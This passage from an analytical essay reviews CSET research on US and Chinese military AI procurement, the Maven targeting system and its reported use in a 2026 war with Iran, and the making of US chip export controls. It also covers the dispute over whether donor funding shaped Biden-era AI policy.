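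Konaev's *U.S. and Chinese Military AI Purchases* (2023) compared the two countries' purchasing records from April to November 2020. The team sorted the purchases into seven categories, including drones and other autonomous vehicles, logistics, and target recognition. According to CSET, the two militaries were giving comparable attention to similar uses of AI.

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
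| AI contracts in the dataset | 300 | 119 |
| Different vendors | 249 | 102 |
| Universities' share of contracts | 3% | 14% |

The table does not show that the United States bought two and a half times as much, because the two governments publish different things and the pandemic was disrupting purchases in both countries. The number of contracts also depends heavily on the researchers' definitions. The 2021 study also used records from 2020 but found nearly three times as many Chinese contracts.

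Neither military seemed to be buying much AI for command and control, though CSET warned that its method might have missed some purchases. Someone sorting public contracts by purpose could easily overlook a project like Maven, the targeting system that Emelia Probasco later studied. The Pentagon was already funding Maven, largely through flexible research contracts and a main contractor that hired other firms.

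McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025) used far more data than the previous study. For *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, they collected 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the PLA had awarded in 2023 and 2024, sorted them with language models and checked a sample by hand. State-owned companies and research institutions with ties to the military still made up 11 of the top 15 suppliers. But of the 338 organisations that had won at least two contracts, nearly three-quarters were companies that reported no state ownership, and two-thirds of those companies were founded after 2010.

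McFaul and colleagues relied on what companies disclosed about their owners, and they expected that many had indirect or hidden ties to the state. The evidence is strong that new companies are selling AI to the PLA, but much weaker that they are independent of the state.

The PLA published 1,039 of these notices between May and December 2023 and 1,249 in the same months of 2024. McFaul and colleagues called this a 16% increase, but it works out at 20%. The notices that gave a price totaled $535.5 million over two years, an average of about $256,000 each. That is at most a sixth of the annual spending estimated in the 2021 study. The gap gives some idea of how much these records leave out, although the estimate could be wrong. The records omit classified purchases and contracts that the PLA offers privately to chosen suppliers. A company may bid for a small public contract partly to get access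 to such contracts.

In *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) studied what the PLA was trying to buy, drawing on more than 9,000 requests for proposals from the same two years and reading a large subset closely. The PLA wanted AI to find American ships and submarines, create and detect deepfakes, and help commanders make decisions. One request was for a system to control more than 80 aircraft or drones at once. Many projects had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, which suggests the PLA was experimenting more than preparing to equip an army.

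A request shows what an officer wanted, but the product may never have worked or even arrived. Probasco and colleagues found no requests for major weapons. They chose not to count requests by type because many were vague or covered several uses, so readers must trust their judgement when they describe an "emphasis". That judgement is hard to check because the requests are no longer online and the authors withheld references to individual documents due to the sensitivity of the material.

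Their Foreign Affairs essay, *China's AI Arsenal* (2026), discusses some of the obstacles. The PLA has little combat experience and lacks many of the datasets it would need to train military AI, according to The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI*. The purchase records also bear on Hannas's argument, because they show that the PLA wants to use language models now, whatever Chinese scientists think of them as a path to general AI. In the Emerging Technology Observatory's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, CSET's researchers report requests to deploy models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and other Chinese companies.

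### The Maven Smart System

CSET had much closer access to the American military. Probasco (2024), in *Building the Tech Coalition*, studied how the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, which deploys at short notice to crises abroad, helped develop the Maven Smart System. Maven combines data from satellites and other sensors, and its image-recognition software highlights possible targets. Maven then passes a proposed strike up the chain of command for approval. The corps improved the system through a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon, which progressed from simulations to live fire at practice targets.

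Probasco wrote that with Maven and about 20 people, the corps had matched the performance of the targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war. That cell had more than 2,000 people and is widely seen as the most efficient in US military history.

Her team interviewed soldiers, Pentagon officials and contractors between June 2023 and February 2024, and watched one development exercise. The corps was a formal partner in the project and shared data from the system. Probasco gives no source for the staffing comparison and does not explain which measure of performance applied to both cells, though the corps was shooting at practice targets and the earlier cell was fighting a war. Company engineers also worked alongside the soldiers, and it is unclear whether the 20 include them. Maven probably saves a great deal of labour, but this evidence does not support the claim of a hundredfold reduction.

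Army leaders hoped to go much further and make 1,000 good decisions an hour, including decisions to reject a target. If 20 people shared that work equally, each would have 72 seconds per decision, or 36 seconds if two people had to examine every target.

The study is more convincing on how the system was developed. Developers worked in 90-day cycles timed to the exercises, so they soon learned what failed. When bad weather made an algorithm less accurate, soldiers noticed and worked with the developers to improve it. At times they switched algorithms off. Probasco confirmed that at least 21 companies took part, and some did so at a loss. She gave much of the credit to a few officers who understood combat, software and government contracting. But she studied a single success, mostly through people who had helped to build it, and a failed project might have had equally capable officers.

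In 2024 Maven's future was uncertain because the corps's version had no guaranteed long-term funding, and Probasco urged the Pentagon to make clearer commitments. The Pentagon later decided to make Maven a formal programme of record, according to an April 2026 DefenseScoop article. In July 2026 Igor Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco published a sequel, *Beyond Targeting*, about using AI in other parts of military planning and operations. According to CSET's summary, they concluded that access to data was critical.

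Sharing data with allies is harder still. Maven can restrict what each user sees, which helped NATO members join a Scarlet Dragon exercise in 2023. *Agile Alliances* (2020), which Andrew Imbrie co-wrote before taking a diplomatic post, argued more broadly that the United States and other democracies should work together on AI research and standards and keep sensitive technology from authoritarian governments. The proposal's value depends on whether allies whose companies compete with one another would agree to its terms.

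The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026 tested Maven far more harshly than any exercise had. The system helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026). That is about 42 an hour, though it can't be compared directly with the army's goal, which includes rejected targets. The figure supports Probasco's account of Maven's speed, but it doesn't show how many people the work took or how often they chose the wrong target.

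One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab, and the cause is disputed. According to Newsweek, press reports citing US officials have attributed the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and excessive reliance on AI. Palantir, which supplies Maven's main software, says there is no evidence that its product was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Stale Imagery* report of September 2026. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's model Claude at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told reporters in June that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played, The Next Web reported. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November.

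## Government posts, chip export rules and the dispute over influence

Several CSET researchers later worked in the Biden administration on subjects they had studied at the centre. Jason Matheny, CSET's first director, held senior White House roles from March 2021 to June 2022 and now heads the RAND Corporation, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026). While in the White House, he hired Ben Buchanan, who stayed until 2025. Buchanan became special adviser for AI, coordinating the administration's work on it, and now teaches at Johns Hopkins University, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Ben Buchanan*.

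Saif Khan worked on semiconductors, AI and quantum computing at the National Security Council (NSC). He then became the Commerce Secretary's main adviser on AI policy, according to *Saif Khan*, his profile at the Institute for Progress (IFP), the think tank where he is now a fellow. Andrew Imbrie, a former CSET senior fellow, advised the US ambassador to the United Nations and her deputy, and has since returned to Georgetown to teach. Emily Weinstein wrote about ways to stop Chinese customers from renting restricted chips through cloud services. She then joined the Commerce Department office that oversees export controls, according to CSET's *Emily S. Weinstein*.

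| Person | Government post | Dates | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jason Matheny | Several senior White House roles | March 2021 to June 2022 | Unconfirmed |
| Tarun Chhabra | NSC senior director for technology | From 2021 | Unconfirmed |
| Ben Buchanan | NSC staff, then White House special adviser for AI | 2021 to 2025 | On loan from Georgetown, at least at first |
| Saif M. Khan | NSC director for technology and national security, then counsellor to the Commerce Secretary | From 2021; end date unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
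| Andrew Lohn | NSC director for emerging technology | 2023 and 2024 | On loan from CSET |
| Andrew Imbrie | Senior adviser on cyber and emerging technology, US Mission to the United Nations | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| Emily Weinstein | Senior adviser, office of the Under Secretary of Commerce for Industry and Security | Unconfirmed | On loan |

No comparable post in the executive branch is known for Remco Zwetsloot or Carrick Flynn.

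### How a loan to the government works

The loans in the table come under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA). The agency, the lending institution and the employee sign an agreement for up to two years, which they can extend by two more, according to the USGS's *Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA) Mobility Program Guidance*. The person on loan has to follow federal ethics rules. The agency can pay all, some or none of the cost, according to AcqNotes, a reference site on government purchasing. Who pays therefore depends on each agreement, and the agreements are hard to find. Since 1997 agencies have not had to send them to OPM, the federal personnel office.

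According to documents the Washington Examiner obtained under the Freedom of Information Act, Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary and benefits while he was on loan, and the federal government reimbursed the university at the end of each month. Taxpayers therefore covered the cost, rather than Open Philanthropy, which provided most of the research centre's funding. His time in the White House was close to the four-year limit on such loans, but it is unclear whether he was on loan throughout.

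### The making of the October 2022 rule

On 7 October 2022 the Commerce Department restricted sales to China of the most powerful AI chips and the equipment for making advanced chips. In an interview that ChinaTalk published in January 2026, Buchanan said the rule began with a small group who arrived at the White House in 2021 already convinced that computing power would decide how far AI advanced. He named Chhabra, Khan, Chris McGuire, Teddy Collins and himself. At least three of the five had worked at CSET.

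The group had little evidence by later standards. In 2020 researchers who went on to found Anthropic had published "scaling laws", which describe how a model's performance improves with more computing power, and GPT-3 had shown what a large investment could produce. Buchanan said he believed in 2021 that the improvement would continue but could not prove it. Most senior officials were busy with the pandemic, Afghanistan and then Ukraine. Buchanan credited Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, with listening to the group and giving it "a lot of rope".

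The proposal then took until the autumn of 2022 to get through the agencies. At one meeting someone addressed Buchanan as "Professor Buchanan" and told him that he had worked out the theory but the others were dealing with practice. He thought the slowness was partly justified, because the government was about to cut one of the world's largest countries off from an important technology and cost Nvidia a good deal of business. Nvidia objected. In September Sullivan said in a speech that the United States should keep as large a lead as possible in certain technologies, and the rule followed within weeks, before ChatGPT came out.

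The group justified the rule partly by pointing to the use of advanced chips in nuclear weapons work and codebreaking. Buchanan says these reasons were sufficient without any belief in human-level AI. But Chris Miller, a historian of the chip industry, thinks "the real cause" was the NSC's conclusion that advanced chips would drive progress in AI, according to Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen*. Miller's view fits Buchanan's description of what the group believed.

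Buchanan is describing his own success, and an official who resisted the rule might tell the story differently. In a remark that bears directly on CSET, he said that many of those involved had written about the theory in 2019 and 2020, so it "was worked out long before" they tried to put it into practice. He took no credit for the CHIPS and Science Act and instead praised Chhabra and Khan for it.

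If he could do it again, he would restrict high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need, from the start instead of about two years later. He would also be more aggressive about chipmaking equipment, put more money into enforcement, and use a different measure of a chip's power. The 2022 limit applied to chips that combined high processing power with fast connections to other chips, so Nvidia could sell China a powerful chip with slower connections. In 2023 the government added a limit on performance density, which is processing power divided by chip area. This limit also makes it harder to get round the rule by replacing one large chip with several small ones.

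### What Khan and Flynn had proposed

The 2022 rule differed from the best-known CSET proposal. In April 2020, Khan and Flynn proposed that exporting countries withhold chipmaking machines so that China would keep buying finished chips from abroad. The rule restricted many of those machines, but it also stopped China from buying the best chips. It more closely matched Buchanan's article from the summer of 2020, which suggested restricting certain processors as well as manufacturing equipment.

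The difference matters because a ban on chips sends Nvidia's Chinese customers to Huawei, so restrictions on chipmaking machines become more important for holding Huawei back. Those restrictions had large gaps. Dean Ball, who had helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, described them to a House subcommittee in November 2025. Ball (2025) said in *Export Control Loopholes* that the United States had set out to deny China the most advanced computing power but had failed to deny it "the machines that make the machines". By then China had lost much of its access to the best imported chips but could still import a lot of equipment, which is nearly the reverse of what Khan and Flynn recommended.

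Khan and others pressed for the rule. Buchanan's account doesn't make clear whether Khan had changed his mind by 2022 or accepted what the agencies would agree to.

The most important restriction on equipment also came before their paper. In July 2019, according to Ball, President Trump persuaded the Dutch government to block sales of ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines to China. CSET was only a few months old then. Khan and Flynn did not originate that policy, though they could argue for extending it.

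### The rules after 2022

The Biden administration tightened the controls in October 2023 to cover chips that fell just below the first limits, and restricted high-bandwidth memory in December 2024. Days before leaving office in January 2025, it issued a much broader rule that would have limited exports of AI chips to most of the world. The Trump administration dropped that rule in May 2025, before companies had to comply.

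The Washington Examiner's account treats the two policies as one. It describes Buchanan's part in restricting chip exports to China and then reports that the Trump administration "ultimately rescinded the rule". The administration rescinded the January 2025 rule, but the controls on China that began in 2022 stayed in force, though Trump later relaxed them. In December 2025 he announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers in return for a quarter of the revenue. The H200 is much stronger than the H20, which Nvidia had designed for China. Khan had been studying the likely effects of H200 sales at the Institute for Progress, which published his work that same month.

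In late 2025 Buchanan told ChinaTalk that a bipartisan consensus was forming around the controls and that lobbying had failed to overcome it. This looks too optimistic. In *Why U.S. Technology Controls Keep Faltering, and How to Save Them* (July 2026), Bloomfield and Gordon described the Trump White House as "far more open" than Biden's to selling China leading AI chips. Congress has been moving the other way. In April 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced a group of export control bills, according to Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026). Another bill, the Chip Security Act, would require companies to verify where their chips end up.

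### Whether the controls worked

Sales of chipmaking equipment to China rose after October 2022. Jordan Schneider, who interviewed Buchanan for ChinaTalk, cited a chart in which they doubled. Some of the increase was probably stockpiling by Chinese firms that expected tighter rules, and some of the machines make only older kinds of chip, so total sales are a poor measure of how much capacity China gained to make advanced chips.

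Ball explained in his testimony how some of the equipment reached China. ASML also makes an older type of machine that uses deep ultraviolet light. It can produce both ordinary 28 nm chips and 7 nm chips, which are advanced enough to fall under US controls. The Dutch government let some Chinese firms buy certain models to make ordinary chips. Ball said firms then stockpiled the machines or moved them to more advanced production lines. He told the subcommittee that every AI chip Huawei makes depends on machines of this type.

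The US strictly limits sales to China by Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, but companies in allied countries, such as Japan's Tokyo Electron, could sell tools that do the same job. Ball said foreign competitors' sales in China had jumped as a result, but gave no figures. China could also buy many components and assemble machines itself.

The United States could close some of these gaps with the Foreign Direct Product Rule, which extends its controls to foreign goods made with American technology. The Biden administration used the rule for chips but chose to negotiate with the Dutch and Japanese over equipment. Buchanan now calls a near-total equipment ban under the rule the more aggressive option. Ball would try diplomacy first and use the rule if that soon failed. Because the two men served opposing presidents, their agreement makes it more credible that equipment was the weak part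 of the policy. Neither had to deal with the damage that forcing allies to comply might do to cooperation on other matters.

Smuggling is harder to measure. In January 2026 federal authorities shut down a network that had bought Nvidia chips through front buyers, removed the labels and rebranded them, according to an opinion article from the Daily Caller News Foundation. One case shows how smugglers work but not how many chips reach China. Buchanan said the best objection to the controls was that the government could not enforce them, though he never heard anyone raise it at the time. He rejected the objection but agreed that the Commerce Department's enforcement bureau had too little money.

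China's chip output gives more support to the controls. Huawei had only a small share of the world's AI chips in 2025, despite heavy state funding that included a new $47.5 billion phase of China's main chip fund in 2024. Chinese AI developers have nevertheless come close to American ones, which Bloomfield and Gordon attribute partly to American chips. The controls probably slowed China's production of AI chips more than they slowed its AI, though no one can say by how much.

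Bloomfield and Gordon argue that the controls also hurt the United States, because they weaken American firms' incentive to invest while important technology leaks out anyway. Sobolik replies in *We Should Starve Adversaries of AI Compute* that the controls do not seem to be materially harming Nvidia, and cites its chief executive's boasts about demand. Sobolik is right about present sales, but Ball was concerned about the longer term, because Nvidia's position depends partly on software developers around the world being used to its chips, and the controls could push Chinese developers towards a rival.

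How much this matters depends on how AI develops. The case for tight controls is strong if more computing power leads to systems that a rival can't easily copy, because a delay of a few years could then matter a great deal. If progress levels off, China will catch up anyway and the lost sales will have achieved little. Brookings describes both possibilities and sees a case for looser controls in the second. AI has kept advancing quickly since 2022, which so far supports the position of the people who wrote the rule.

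### The 2023 order and the 2024 memorandum

Buchanan's later work in the White House was broader. On 30 October 2023, Biden signed an executive order on AI that gave federal agencies more than 100 tasks. It required companies building the most capable models to report on their work to the government, and required owners of large computing clusters to disclose them. The administration used the Defense Production Act, a law that gives the president powers over industry, to obtain the results of companies' safety tests. Buchanan defended this as a small burden and told ChinaTalk that one chief executive had estimated the work at about one day of one employee's time a year. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025.

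Matheny, CSET's former director, may also have contributed to the order from outside government. He said at an internal meeting in October 2023 that RAND's analyses had "informed new export controls" and an executive action expected the following week, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. Senator Ted Cruz wrote to him in September 2024 to ask exactly what RAND had done, according to the Benton Institute's *Sen Cruz Sounds Alarm Over Industry Role in AI Czar Harris' Censorship* (2024).

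Biden's October 2024 National Security Memorandum on AI was meant to get the best commercial models into use at the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies. Buchanan worked on it and wanted agencies to redesign their work around the new systems. He illustrated the danger of moving slowly with the example of the tank, which Britain and France invented and Germany later used to greater effect. The administration left office three months after Biden signed the memorandum, and a year later Buchanan said he did not know what had become of it.

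### The charge of donor influence

In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Three senators leading work on AI legislation each had such a fellow, according to Lazzaro's (2023) summary of the article for Fortune, *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*. Critics feared that the fellows would draw attention to long-term dangers and away from rules that would restrain technology companies now. The Horizon Institute, which Zwetsloot founded, has faced similar criticism. Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, thinks it is improper for Horizon's fellows to work on policies in which their funder has an interest.

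Cruz took up the accusation in letters to four federal agencies on 1 July 2024. In his letter to the National Science Foundation (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024), he pointed out that the agencies had reported completing all the tasks due within 180 days of Biden's order, yet had hired only 150 people for AI work. He suspected that outside groups had supplied the rest of the staff through IPA loans. He cited a press report that Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder whose fortune funds Open Philanthropy, was paying for fellows at the NSC, the Pentagon and the Commerce Department. He concluded that large AI companies were "influencing the Biden administration's AI policy from the inside".

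His evidence for this was weak. Agencies could have given the work to existing staff, as he acknowledged in the letter, and he was still requesting records. He also wrote that the foundation wanted funding for 1,630 IPA positions, so such loans are an ordinary way for it to find scientists. His point about secrecy was stronger. When agencies don't have to report who is on loan or who pays them, the public can't easily check whether a donor has bought a place in government. His letter to the foundation does not mention CSET or Buchanan.

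The Washington Examiner made the connection to CSET in April 2026. Its argument starts with Moskovitz, who funded Open Philanthropy, which provided almost all of CSET's money. Matheny and Buchanan went from CSET to the White House, where Buchanan helped to restrict chip exports. Moskovitz had also invested in Anthropic's first large funding round in early 2021, and in 2025 Anthropic urged the Trump administration to keep the export controls. An American AI company could well gain from a policy that holds back its Chinese competitors.

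The timing is evidence against the claim that the investment produced the policy. Khan, Flynn and Buchanan published their arguments in 2020, before Anthropic had raised any money, and Anthropic's letter came more than two years after the rule. The terms of Buchanan's loan are also evidence against it, because the government reimbursed his salary. The Examiner acknowledges that his and Matheny's ties to CSET do not mean that donors dictated their opinions, and it reported no instruction from a donor. In 2025, Moskovitz moved his Anthropic stake, reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest.

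Buchanan told the Examiner that he had "scrupulously complied with all legal and ethics rules" and answered only to Biden and senior White House staff. He pointed out that Trump had also used the IPA to hire AI experts. This is a good reply to the charge that he took orders from a donor, but it does not address the subtler concern that donors choose whom to support. Open Philanthropy set out in 2019 to fund advisers who already took the dangers of AI seriously, and it had no need to tell them what to think. Its money made it more likely that people with those views would be available when a new administration was hiring. Companies that opposed the export controls had influence too, and Buchanan recalled heavy lobbying against the rules.

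He has since gained a direct connection to Anthropic. He disclosed in the ChinaTalk interview that he does some advising for it and for other AI and cybersecurity companies. He took on this work after leaving government, so it can't explain a rule from 2022, but it is a reason to read his current advice on AI policy with more care.

In May 2026 Buchanan and Ball wrote a New York Times article, "This Is What Should Unite the Right and the Left on A.I." They called for tighter export controls on advanced chips and mandatory safety audits of the most capable models, according to AI Law Wiki's *News-Ball-Buchanan-Bipartisan-AI-Security-May-2026* (2026). They acknowledged that they "disagree on plenty". Ball had worked in the Trump White House, so his support makes it harder to dismiss the case for controls as a product of CSET's funding.
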